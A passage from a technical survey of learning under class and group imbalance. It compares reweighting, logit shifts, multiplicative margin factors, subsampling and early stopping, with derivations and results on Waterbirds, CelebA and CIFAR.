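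For two classes, 0 and 1, we can trace the difference to a single factor. The group-adjusted loss predicts class 1 when

$$\sum_a \frac{P(1,a)\,P(0,a)}{P(a)}\,\bigl[P(x \mid 1,a) - P(x \mid 0,a)\bigr] > 0 ,$$

while the group-balanced rule omits the fraction. In Waterbirds, the fraction is 2.8 times as large for water as for land, so the adjusted loss gives too much influence to what the crop would mean on water. If the fraction is the same for both attribute values, as when the classes are equally common and the correlation is symmetric, the two methods make the same predictions even where their probabilities differ.

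A shift can avoid this problem if the model has a separate logit for each group, as in the method of Mahajan and colleagues. Adding the exponentials of the shifted logits then gives the group-balanced rule, whether or not $x$ reveals $a$.

Missing groups also break the equivalence, however much data there is. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, reweighting has no examples of that group to weight. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumption about $P(x \mid y,a)$, a model can still infer the missing group. Up to a constant, the log-probability of waterbirds on land is that of landbirds on land, minus that of landbirds on water, plus that of waterbirds on water. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested methods for handling missing groups on photographs of coloured objects held by a robot arm, leaving some combinations of shape and colour out of training. Of the methods they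 compared, only their own, which uses logit adjustment, consistently improved on ERM.

### When the model is too simple

All these proofs assume that the model can represent the correct probabilities. If it cannot, minimizing cross-entropy gives the closest available approximation, averaged over the data used for fitting. Reweighting therefore gives the best approximation for the balanced population, while a post-hoc shift adjusts the best approximation for the original population.

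Statisticians faced the same choice in logistic regression with rare outcomes. In a case-control study, researchers may include every patient with a rare disease but only a fraction of the healthy people. If the logistic model is right, this selection multiplies the odds of disease by a constant, so it changes the intercept but not the slopes. Researchers can correct the intercept afterwards or weight each person by the inverse of their selection probability. Menon and colleagues cite Xie and Manski (1989) for weighting and King and Zeng (2001) for correcting the intercept.

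When the model is right, correcting the log-odds uses the data more efficiently than inverse-probability weighting. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proves this for datasets that keep all rare examples and a sample of the common ones. In large samples, the log-odds correction never has higher variance, and the two methods have equal variance if the sampled common examples still vastly outnumber the rare ones. The advantage comes from avoiding extreme weights. An example kept with a probability of 1 in 100 gets a weight of 100 and can dominate the fit, while the corresponding correction to the log-odds is only $\log 100 = 4.6$.

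When the model is wrong, the slopes also depend on the mix of classes, and correcting the intercept cannot fix them. Weighting then has the advantage of minimising the loss on the population of interest, although this does not guarantee the highest accuracy.

### What this means for a linear last layer

A linear layer is the right model for two classes if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, show that the log-odds are then

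$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid z)}{P(0 \mid z)} = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} z + b + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0},$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the class means and $b$ is a constant. The class frequencies affect only the intercept, so weighting and shifting agree. *Rethinking Class Imbalance in Machine Learning* (2023) had suggested that logit adjustment of a linear layer relies on equal covariances.

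If the classes' covariances differ, the log-odds contain squared terms that a linear layer cannot express. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with unlimited data as one class becomes extremely rare. For both squared loss and a close substitute for cross-entropy, the direction of the fitted weights stops depending on the rare class's covariance.

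A small example shows the cost. Let the class means differ by 2 along each of two coordinates. The common class has a variance of 1 along both, and the rare class has a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Under squared loss, the weights point in the direction

$$w \propto (\rho_1 \Sigma_1 + \rho_0 \Sigma_0)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\rho_k$ is the share of the total weight on class $k$. The next table gives each classifier the intercept that makes its accuracy equal in the two classes.

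| | Direction of $w$ | Accuracy in each class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, one class extremely rare | (1, 1) | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| Classes weighted equally | (1, 5) | 86.4% | 93.9% |

The unweighted layer does not account for how noisy the first coordinate is in the rare class. Shifting the class logits, either after training or inside the loss, moves only the intercept, so it cannot raise both of the layer's class accuracies above 80.9%. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes that gradient descent on the adjusted loss is equivalent to ordinary training followed by a change in the intercepts. For a linear layer, this holds at every step if the starting intercepts differ by the same constants.

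### Class reweighting as uniform data augmentation

Guéneau and colleagues describe class reweighting as a form of data augmentation. With $N_1$ rare and $N_0$ common examples, weighting each rare example by $N_0$ and each common one by $N_1$ is the same as copying examples until both classes have $N_0 N_1$. This augmentation is uniform because every example in a class gets the same number of copies.

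They prove that such copying adds the same constant to the true log-odds of every input. The ranking of the inputs therefore stays the same, and so does any measure that depends only on the ranking, such as AUROC. They conclude that rebalancing classes alone cannot improve classification performance.

That conclusion is too broad for fitted models, because the proof concerns the true probabilities. For a fitted logistic regression, Guéneau and colleagues offer a heuristic argument and a simulation in which reweighting changed little except the intercept. But in the example with unequal covariances, equal class weights raise AUROC by more than six points, because the linear layer is the wrong model.

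Group weights differ within a class. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land gets about 19 times the weight of each waterbird on water. This changes what the average waterbird looks like, so it can change how images rank even by their true probabilities.

### Refitting with group weights or equal groups

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* that, with unlimited data, subsampling the groups to equal size has the same solution as weighting them, for any loss and any distribution. Both methods then minimize the plain average of the group losses, so this equivalence, unlike the one between weights and logit shifts, does not require the model to be correct.

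They also derive the solutions for a linear layer with squared loss, when each group's features are normally distributed with the same covariance. Suppose that the core coordinate has mean $y$ and the spurious coordinate has mean $2a$, where $y$ and $a$ are each $\pm 1$. Both coordinates have independent noise with variance 1. The classes are equally common, and $y$ and $a$ agree 95% of the time. Their formulas then give these results:

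| | Core weight : spurious weight | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted without balancing | 1 : 1.02 | 98.3% | 23.2% |
| Groups weighted or subsampled | 1 : 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Balancing sets the spurious weight to zero here because the differences due to class and attribute are perpendicular once the noise covariance is taken into account. Under the same condition, $P(x \mid y,a)$ splits into a class factor and an attribute factor, so a model trained with the group-adjusted loss also learns to ignore the spurious coordinate. Otherwise, the groups' normalising constants do not split this way, a problem Mahajan and colleagues handle with a learned constant.

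Welfert and colleagues then refitted the last layer of trained networks on validation data, using logistic regression with a strong L1 penalty. CMNIST consists of coloured digits, and the classifier must tell 0–4 from 5–9.

| Worst-group accuracy | CMNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 90.9% | 43.3% | 85.5% |
| Groups subsampled | 93.0% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| Groups weighted | 94.6% | 78.3% | 90.0% |

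The two methods were almost equal on Waterbirds. The gap on CelebA was smaller than the standard deviation of the subsampling results there (3.1 points), but the gap on CMNIST was larger than the standard deviation for that dataset (0.4 points). Such differences can arise only because the data are limited.

### A post-hoc group shift can fail where the loss version works

The intercepts of a linear layer can absorb a class shift, but not the part of a group shift that depends on $a$, so the post-hoc and loss versions can give different results for group shifts.

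The normally distributed example shows the consequence. Once the group frequencies are accounted for, the log-odds depend only on the core coordinate, so a linear layer is the right model for the group-adjusted loss. It is the wrong model for ordinary training on the correlated data. There, the spurious coordinate $s$ contributes

$$\log\frac{19e^{2s} + e^{-2s}}{e^{2s} + 19e^{-2s}}$$

to the true log-odds. This is 2.65 at $s = 1$ and 2.94 at both $s = 2$ and $s = 3$. The contribution levels off because, once the attribute is clear, a larger $s$ adds no information about the label.

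A linear layer can only approximate this curve with a straight line. A line that is correct at $s = 2$ gives 1.47 at $s = 1$ and 4.41 at $s = 3$. For an example with $a = +1$, the post-hoc group shift subtracts 2.94, which leaves −1.47 at $s = 1$ and +1.47 at $s = 3$. So the prediction still depends on how strongly the spurious feature appears, even with the true attribute and unlimited data. Fitting the layer with group weights, or with the group shift inside the loss, avoids this error.

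## What happens when the model can fit its training data perfectly?

With unlimited data and a flexible model, reweighting and the logit-adjusted loss agree because both correct the class frequencies. They also agree on separable data if training goes on long enough, but there both lose their effect, since a linear layer approaches the max-margin classifier whatever weights or additive shifts its loss contains. Most training ends far from that limit, but the weights can lose enough of their effect to hurt the classifier long before then.

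### Why loss weights fade

With two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, a linear layer has log-odds $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is now the feature vector. The margin of training example $i$ is $m_i = y_i\, w \cdot x_i$. The example's cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m_i})$, which is close to $e^{-m_i}$ when the margin is large.

If the data are separable, some $w$ gives every example a positive margin. Doubling that $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and gradient descent keeps making $w$ longer. Write $w = R\,u$, where $u$ has length 1, and let $m_i(u)$ be the margin under $u$ alone. If example $i$ has weight $\omega_i$, the total loss is approximately

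$$\sum_i \omega_i\, e^{-R\, m_i(u)} = \sum_i \exp\!\left(-R\left[m_i(u) - \frac{\log \omega_i}{R}\right]\right).$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting $(\log \omega_i)/R$ from the example's margin, and this amount shrinks to zero as $R$ grows. Meanwhile, the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the sum. At $R = 20$, an example with a margin of 0.5 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 1. Lowering the loss then mostly means increasing the smallest margin, so the direction of $w$ approaches that of the max-margin classifier.

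*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and repeating an example does not move the widest gap between the classes.

Byrd and Lipton noticed the effect in experiments in 2019, when weights made little difference to deep networks that had separated their training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, then proved it for linear models. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the distance between the direction of $w$ and the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

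$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, \omega) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the widest possible margin and $M$ limits how unequal the weights may be. The vector $p^*$ is largest for the examples that determine the max-margin boundary, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from $p^*$. The weights appear only in the numerator. They can speed up or slow down convergence, but they don't change its limit or its $1/\log t$ rate. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

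If a linear model can separate only part of the data, the weights permanently affect how it fits the rest. Xu and colleagues show that the loss on the inseparable part has a unique minimum, which depends on the weights.

### The vector-scaling loss

Weights and additive shifts are two of three ways to adjust the loss. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined all three in the vector-scaling loss:

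$$\ell(x, y) = \omega_y \log\!\left(1 + e^{\iota_y}\, e^{-\Delta_y\, y\, w \cdot x}\right).$$

The weight is $\omega_y$, the additive shift is $\iota_y$ and the multiplicative factor is $\Delta_y > 0$. The loss is ordinary reweighting when $\iota_y = 0$ and $\Delta_y = 1$. It is the logit-adjusted loss when $\omega_y = \Delta_y = 1$ and $\iota_y$ is the log of the ratio of the other class's frequency to this class's frequency. In the group version, all three depend on the group instead of the class.

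Their Theorem 1 concerns separable data. Let $w_R$ minimise the total loss among all weight vectors of length at most $R$. As $R$ grows, the direction of $w_R$ approaches that of the solution to

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \cdot x_i \ge \frac{\Delta_-}{\Delta_+} \;\text{ if } y_i = +1, \qquad w \cdot x_i \le -1 \;\text{ if } y_i = -1 .$$

Neither $\omega$ nor $\iota$ appears in this problem. If the factors are equal, the solution is the ordinary max-margin classifier. If the rare class $+1$ has half the factor of the common class, its required margin is twice as wide as the common class's.

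The proof compares two vectors of the same length. An equivalent form of the problem requires every margin to be at least $1/\Delta_i$. Let $\hat w$ be its solution, stretched by a factor $\rho$ to length $R$. Every example then has $\Delta_i m_i \ge \rho$, so the total loss is at most

$$n\, \omega_{\max}\, e^{\iota_{\max} - \rho}.$$

Now take a vector of the same length that points in a clearly different direction. Since $\hat w$ is the only vector of its length or shorter that meets all the requirements, the other vector must fall short on at least one example by some fraction $\varepsilon$. For large $\rho$, that example alone has a loss of at least

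$$\tfrac12\, \omega_{\min}\, e^{\iota_{\min} - (1-\varepsilon)\rho}.$$

The stretched $\hat w$ therefore has the lower loss as soon as

$$e^{\varepsilon \rho} > 2n\, \frac{\omega_{\max}}{\omega_{\min}}\, e^{\iota_{\max} - \iota_{\min}} .$$

The right-hand side is fixed, so the condition always holds once $w$ is long enough. Larger weights or shifts only increase the length required. Kini and colleagues also prove, for an exponential loss instead of cross-entropy, that gradient descent with infinitely small steps has the same limit.

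### A two-example illustration

Suppose there are only two training examples, one common and one rare, whose feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ and infinitely small steps from $w = 0$, the common example's margin after training time $t$ is $\log(1 + t)$. The rare example's margin is

$$\log(1 + \omega t) \;\text{ with a weight } \omega, \qquad \frac{1}{\Delta}\log(1 + \Delta^2 t) \;\text{ with a factor } \Delta .$$

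Under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, an additive shift $\iota$ changes the loss to $e^{\iota - m} = e^{\iota} e^{-m}$. This is the same as multiplying the loss by a weight of $e^{\iota}$, so shifts and weights are equivalent at every step of training. Under cross-entropy, they differ while the margins are small and become interchangeable as the margins grow.

The next table gives the rare example's margin divided by the common example's margin. The weight is 62.5, the ratio of the largest group's size to the smallest group's size in Waterbirds.

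| Training time $t$ | Weight of 62.5, or shift of 4.14 | Factor of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 |

The weight has most of its effect at the start. By $t = 10$ the rare example's margin is about 4.0 larger than the common one's. The difference then levels off near 4.1, so it matters less as both margins grow.

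The factor $\Delta_y$ does the opposite, slowing the fit to the rare example at first and helping it later. Kini and colleagues attribute the early harm to the gradient, which $\Delta_y$ multiplies exactly as the weight $\omega_y$ does when all logits are zero at the start of training. Giving the rare class a wide margin requires a small factor, which at first acts like a small weight. They therefore recommend combining factors with additive shifts, which can offset the early harm and lose their influence later.

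An experiment tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 100-fold class imbalance. After 200 epochs, a network trained with factors alone classified about 93% of its training images correctly, and one trained with both factors and shifts classified about 97% correctly. After 300 epochs, the two networks had very similar class-balanced test accuracies.

The effect of the factors also depends on which logits they multiply. In the softmax version of the loss, each class's factor multiplies that class's logit, so with two classes the loss depends on $\Delta_1 f_1 - \Delta_0 f_0$ for examples of both classes. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* points out that such factors do not change the limit when there are two classes. With three or more, they can prevent the model from fitting separable training data. Multiplying all of an example's logits by the factor for that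 example's class avoids both problems.

### Class factors move the intercept, group factors can change the weights

Multiplicative factors are no remedy for a spurious feature if they depend only on the class. Kini and colleagues prove that, when a linear layer has a free intercept, the solution with margin ratio $\delta = \Delta_-/\Delta_+$ makes the same predictions as the ordinary max-margin classifier with a shifted threshold:

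$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}\!\left(w \cdot x + b + \frac{\delta - 1}{\delta + 1}\right),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are scaled so that the closest examples have margins of 1. With $\delta = 2$, the shift is one third, which gives the closest rare examples a margin of 4/3 and the closest common ones 2/3. The relative weights of the bird and the background stay as they were.

Factors that depend on the group can change the direction of $w$, because they set different margins for groups in the same class. Kini and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds by training a whole ResNet-50 for 300 epochs and testing it after the last one. For each group's factor, they divided the group's size by that of the largest group and raised the result to the power 0.3, which gives 0.29 for waterbirds on land.

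| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Minimising the average loss | With Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive group shifts | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative group factors | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The factors added seven points to plain cross-entropy and almost five to Group DRO. Additive shifts made little difference, as the theorem predicts, but this only weakly supports the theorem because the published formula gives small groups lower shifts than large ones, which is the wrong direction for this loss. Either the formula contains a sign error or the shifts worked against the small groups.

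### A shift applied after training has to grow with the logits

A post-hoc class shift $s$ changes the rule "predict $+1$ if $R\,u \cdot x > 0$" to

$$R\,u \cdot x + s > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u \cdot x > -\frac{s}{R} .$$

If the class frequencies fix $s$, the boundary moves by $s/R$, so the correction shrinks as training makes $w$ longer. On Waterbirds the class shift is 1.20, which is 30% of a typical log-odds of 4 but only 3% of a typical log-odds of 40. The effect of the logit-adjusted loss shrinks for the same reason, since for a linear layer using this loss amounts to ordinary training followed by a fixed change in the intercepts.

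Choosing the shift on held-out data solves this problem. If the logits become ten times as large, so does the best shift, and the boundary stays in the same place. Training data can't be used to choose the shift, because every threshold in the gap between the classes classifies all the training examples correctly.

*An Analytical Model* shows that, in the limit, the logit-adjusted loss leads to the same max-margin classifier as ordinary cross-entropy. On Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples, that classifier does badly on rare classes because noise from the common classes' examples dominates the rare classes' weight vectors. Shifting the logits by the right amount after training largely corrects this. A carefully tuned shift does better than margin adjustment (which multiplies all of an example's logits by a factor for its class) when all classes are equally easy to recognise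 or the common ones are easier. In other cases, margin adjustment may be better.

A group shift meant to cancel a spurious feature must also grow with the logits.

### Larger models can do worse on rare groups

The effect that theory predicts in the limit also appears in ordinary training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found it in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by making models larger while weighting every example by the inverse of its group's frequency. On CelebA they widened a ResNet-10. On Waterbirds they froze a ResNet-18, expanded its features with random projections and fitted an unregularized logistic regression, a setup close to last-layer retraining.

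| | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training data | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training data | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy rose with model size on both datasets. Without group weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so the weights helped only models too small to fit all the training data.

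Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. The max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A large model can bring any example up to that margin by using random details of its features, but each example memorised this way makes the vector longer. In Waterbirds, a classifier that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 images with unusual backgrounds. If a classifier that relies on the bird misclassified 10% of all images before memorising any, it would have to memorise about 480, so relying on the background would give the shorter vector.

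They prove a version of this for a linear model with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many noise coordinates. When the spurious coordinate is much less noisy than the core one and the minority groups are tiny (at most one example in 2001), the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Without the noise coordinates, the reweighted classifier misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group. The theorem covers an extreme case, but simulations showed the same pattern when 90% of the examples were in the majority groups. When all groups were equally large, bigger models did better on the worst group.

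The assumption about noise is important, but Sagawa and colleagues say it need not hold in real data. A core feature could be perfectly reliable but so complicated that using it requires a weight vector with a large norm, which might have the same effect as noise.

Subsampling avoids the problem because it removes examples. When the majority groups are cut to the size of the smallest group, relying on the core feature leaves fewer examples to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% and a mean accuracy of 88.9%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. Weighting and subsampling have the same solution when data are unlimited, but this equivalence also fails when the data are separable.

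Discarding data can also make a classifier less accurate overall. Kini and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of the Waterbirds images. Subsampling the groups gave the best worst-group accuracy, ahead of group-dependent margins, but in one comparison it more than tripled the overall error rate.

### Stopping early keeps the effect of the weights

Since loss weights act mainly at the start of training, one remedy is to stop before their effect fades. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network distinguished the common classes from each other by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the rare classes from each other only by step 183. With class weights, it had learned all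 three distinctions fairly evenly by step 70.

Their explanation uses a simplified model that replaces the feature extractor with a separate feature vector for each example. Training freely adjusts these vectors, along with the last layer, to minimise squared error. When both start from very small values, the model learns each distinction between classes in time proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how strongly that distinction shows up in the training labels. If common classes have $r$ times as many examples as rare ones, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{r}$ times as large for distinctions among common classes as for distinctions among rare ones.

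Weights multiply the speed of each distinction by a different amount. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the times become nearly equal:

| Common-to-rare ratio $r$ | Slowest time ÷ fastest time, no weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.29 |

With weights, the ratio never exceeds $\sqrt2$. Both versions end with identical logits because the model can fit every label exactly. The analysis covers class imbalance and progress on the training data, so it does not show when to stop training to avoid a spurious feature. It is consistent with LaBonte and colleagues' long fine-tuning runs, where worst-group accuracy under class weights first rose and then collapsed.

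### Losses with heavier tails

Another remedy changes the loss itself. Weights fade because cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Wang and colleagues replaced this tail with a power of the margin:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\bigl(m - (\beta - 1)\bigr)^{\alpha}} \qquad\text{for } m \ge \beta,$$

with an ordinary decreasing curve, such as a rescaled logistic loss, below $\beta$. When $w = R\,u$ is long, the total loss is approximately

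$$\frac{1}{R^{\alpha}} \sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{m_i(u)^{\alpha}} .$$

The length $R$ now factors out of the sum, so the weights keep their full influence on the direction in the limit. In the two-example problem with $\alpha = 1$, the rare example's margin ends up $\omega^{1/3}$ times the common one's, or 4.0 times for a weight of 62.5. An additive shift $s$ inside the loss still loses its effect, because it becomes negligible next to $R\,m_i(u)$ as $R$ grows. Reweighting and logit adjustment therefore have different limits under such a loss.

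The cube root suggests that weights should be larger than usual, and Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two well-separated clusters in many dimensions. If one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, they prove that weights near $\tau^3$, instead of the usual $\tau$, give a low test error. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has a balanced error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

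They then trained networks past 100% training accuracy on images of cats and dogs with a 10-to-1 imbalance, and on a 2% subset of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 images. On both datasets, reweighting gave higher test accuracy with the heavy-tailed loss than with cross-entropy, by up to nine points, and larger weights increased the advantage. Raising the weights to a higher power hardly changed the results for cross-entropy.

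Early stopping improved results with both losses and narrowed the gap between them. The heavy-tailed loss was still ahead on cats and dogs but only about level on CelebA. It was competitive with other methods designed for imbalanced data, but not clearly better. The vector-scaling loss beat it by two points on cats and dogs, but only after a wider search over settings raised the vector-scaling loss's accuracy by ten points from 58.6%. On CelebA the two were about equal, but when each was combined with Group DRO, the heavy-tailed loss was eight points ahead in worst-group accuracy.

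### How close does training come to these limits?

Ordinary gradient descent does not come close to the max-margin classifier in any reasonable time. For 4795 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the condition at the end of Kini and colleagues' proof requires $\rho$ to exceed 92 without weights and 133 with weights in a ratio of 62.5. Since $\rho$ grows roughly like $\log t$, the second value corresponds to more than $10^{57}$ steps. The bound is loose, but Hill and colleagues also found that refitted last layers had still not reached the max-margin direction after ten times the usual training. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient makes convergence considerably faster.

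Whole networks in common benchmarks also stop short of the limit. If they had reached it, additive shifts would not help and multiplicative factors would work better. Kini and colleagues instead found that additive shifts beat multiplicative factors on each of four imbalanced versions of CIFAR, by 0.3 to 5.0 points after 200 or 300 epochs. Combining the two was best or level with the best. They suspect that the factors slow training so much that the networks had not yet fitted their data. They chose the settings for every loss on the same images they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the results for every method.

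A penalty on large weights stops $w$ from growing indefinitely, so a linear layer stays away from the limit however long it trains. In a small simulation, Kini and colleagues trained one classifier for a million steps with a mild penalty. Its balanced error closely matched that of an unpenalised classifier stopped after about 300 steps, when the two weight vectors had the same length. Loss weights therefore still matter in a last layer fitted with a reasonably strong penalty, as in DFR, even if the features separate the data.

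The theory covers less for whole networks. The proofs of Kini and colleagues assume fixed features, and the extension by Xu and colleagues excludes networks with bias terms. The evidence that the effect of reweighting fades in whole networks comes from experiments, and those of Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA show that this can happen within an ordinary training run. A post-hoc shift is easier to check. If the best shift on held-out data is several times the one given by the class frequencies, the logits have grown too large for the standard correction to be enough.

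## What happens with the small datasets used for last-layer retraining?

Last-layer retraining often has only a few examples per feature, and sometimes fewer than one. This puts it between unlimited data, where the usual weights are exactly right, and separable data, where weights lose their effect. Weights still work here, but they must be larger than those calculated from the class frequencies, and they make the direction of the fitted layer less accurate. If the only problem is a rare class, moving the intercept loses the least accuracy and discarding data loses the most. A spurious feature changes this ranking because moving the intercept cannot remove the feature's effect.

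### Between the two extremes

Let $D = d/n$ be the number of features per example. When DFR retrains the last layer on MultiNLI, a balanced subset has 3,678 sentence pairs with 768 BERT features each, so $D$ is about 0.2. On Waterbirds, there are about 500 images with 2,048 features each, so $D$ is about 4, although many of those features are correlated.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study values of $D$ between 0 and 1. They argue that refitting usually falls in this range because a linear layer often cannot separate held-out examples. But examples can still be separable when $D$ is below 1. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features ($D = 0.4$), and a linear classifier separated them perfectly.

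Lyu and colleagues also show why overfitting hurts the rare class more. On new data, the logits of each class follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of the boundary. For the training examples, training moves that part to the edge of the margin, so they are all classified correctly. In their simulation, 15% of the examples belonged to the rare class, and more than half of that class's curve had been moved in this way. A rare class can therefore fit well in training and still do badly on new data. They found the same pattern in frozen features, for example with 555 CIFAR-10 images and 512 features.

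Stromberg and colleagues use squared loss for their main results, which keeps the weights from losing their effect on separable data. For a margin $m$, the loss is $\tfrac12(m-1)^2$, which also penalises margins above 1. It therefore has a single best solution when there are more examples than features, and that solution depends on the weights.

### The weight that equalises the errors

In their model, the features of class $y = \pm 1$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean $y\mu$ and variance 1. The signal strength $s$ is the length of $\mu$, which is half the distance between the class means. The rare class makes up a share $p$ of the data. When $s = 2$, a classifier with the optimal direction and a boundary halfway between the means misclassifies 2.3% of each class.

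Weighting each rare example by $r = (1-p)/p$ gives the two classes equal total weight. Stromberg and colleagues let $d$ and $n$ grow together and prove that the two classes have equal errors at a different weight:

$$\tilde\rho = r + (r-1)\,\frac{D}{2p - D}, \qquad D < 2p .$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $D = 0.2$, the weight is $4 + 3 \times 0.2/0.2 = 7$ instead of the usual $r = 4$. As $D$ goes to zero, the weight returns to $r$.

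Rewriting the formula in terms of class sizes makes the reason clearer:

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{n_{\text{common}} - d/2}{n_{\text{rare}} - d/2} .$$

Suppose there are 200 rare examples, 800 common ones and 200 features. A linear layer with 200 adjustable weights can partly fit the noise in its training examples. Under the equal-error weight, each class takes up half of this capacity. The rare class's average training residual is then half as large as it would be on new examples, because overfitting removes $100/200$ of it. For the common class, overfitting removes only $100/800$. The rare examples therefore affect the intercept less than their nominal weight alone would have them do, and the correct weight is $(800-100)/(200-100) = 7$.

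The condition $D < 2p$ means that the rare class has more than $d/2$ examples, or equivalently that a class-balanced subset has more examples than features. Otherwise, the two error curves never meet, and Stromberg and colleagues recommend making the weight as large as possible.

They prove that $\tilde\rho$ also minimises the worst-class error if a larger weight always lowers the rare class's error and raises the common class's. This assumption fails when the classes are far apart. For $p = D = 0.2$, plain fitting has a lower worst-class error than weighting by $\tilde\rho$ once $s$ exceeds about 3.6, although both errors are then below 0.2%.

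### Image experiments and the effective dimension

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on a ResNet-34. They fine-tuned the network with cross-entropy, then refitted its last layer with squared loss on held-out images. They repeated each refit on ten random samples of the same size.

Using all of the network's features would make $D$ far too large to apply the formula. They therefore counted an effective dimension, the number of principal directions that together account for 99% of the variance. This was 3 for a CelebA task in which 21% of the people had straight hair, and 2 for a CIFAR-10 task with 9% aeroplanes and 91% trucks. The formula then gives these weights:

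| | Examples in the refit | Usual weight | Equal-error weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, straight hair | 1000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| CelebA, straight hair | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |

In the experiments, the best weight grew as the sample shrank. With 20 CelebA images, the equal-error weight gave much better worst-class accuracy than the usual weight. It also predicted the best weight fairly well on CIFAR-10, though a sample of 20 contained only one or two aeroplanes and the results were noisy. With 1000 CelebA images, neither weight was best, which Stromberg and colleagues attribute to a small difference between the validation and test data or to the network's imperfect generalisation.

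A third task, with 17% deer and 83% horses, tested the condition on $D$. The effective dimension was 9, so 20 images gave $D = 0.45$, above the limit of 0.34. Even a weight of 60 did not make the errors of the two classes equal.

The effective dimension is the weakest part of the recipe, and Stromberg and colleagues call it heuristic. Exact least squares without a penalty can use a low-variance direction as easily as a high-variance one, so under the theory the dimension should include every direction in which the features vary. The smaller count presumably works because brief training leaves many low-variance directions almost unused. That count could be too small for other ways of fitting the layer. Holstege and colleagues found that a few directions held most of the variance in the features they tested, yet on Waterbirds their whitened layer did better by relying on directions with much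 less variance.

### Shift, weight or subsample?

Stromberg and colleagues do not make a comparison with moving the intercept, but their formulas allow one. The table below gives values calculated from those formulas for $s = 2$ and $p = D = 0.2$, not published results. The last column gives the size of a balanced dataset that would produce an equally accurate direction, assuming 1000 examples and 200 features.

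| | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Equivalent balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fitting | 9.4% | 1.7% | 919 |
| Plain fitting, intercept moved to zero | 4.2% | 4.2% | 919 |
| Usual weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 760 |
| Equal-error weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 640 |
| Common class subsampled | 9.1% | 9.1% | 400 |

Plain fitting finds the most accurate direction but puts the boundary too close to the rare class. Setting the intercept to zero moves the boundary to the midpoint between the class means without changing the direction.

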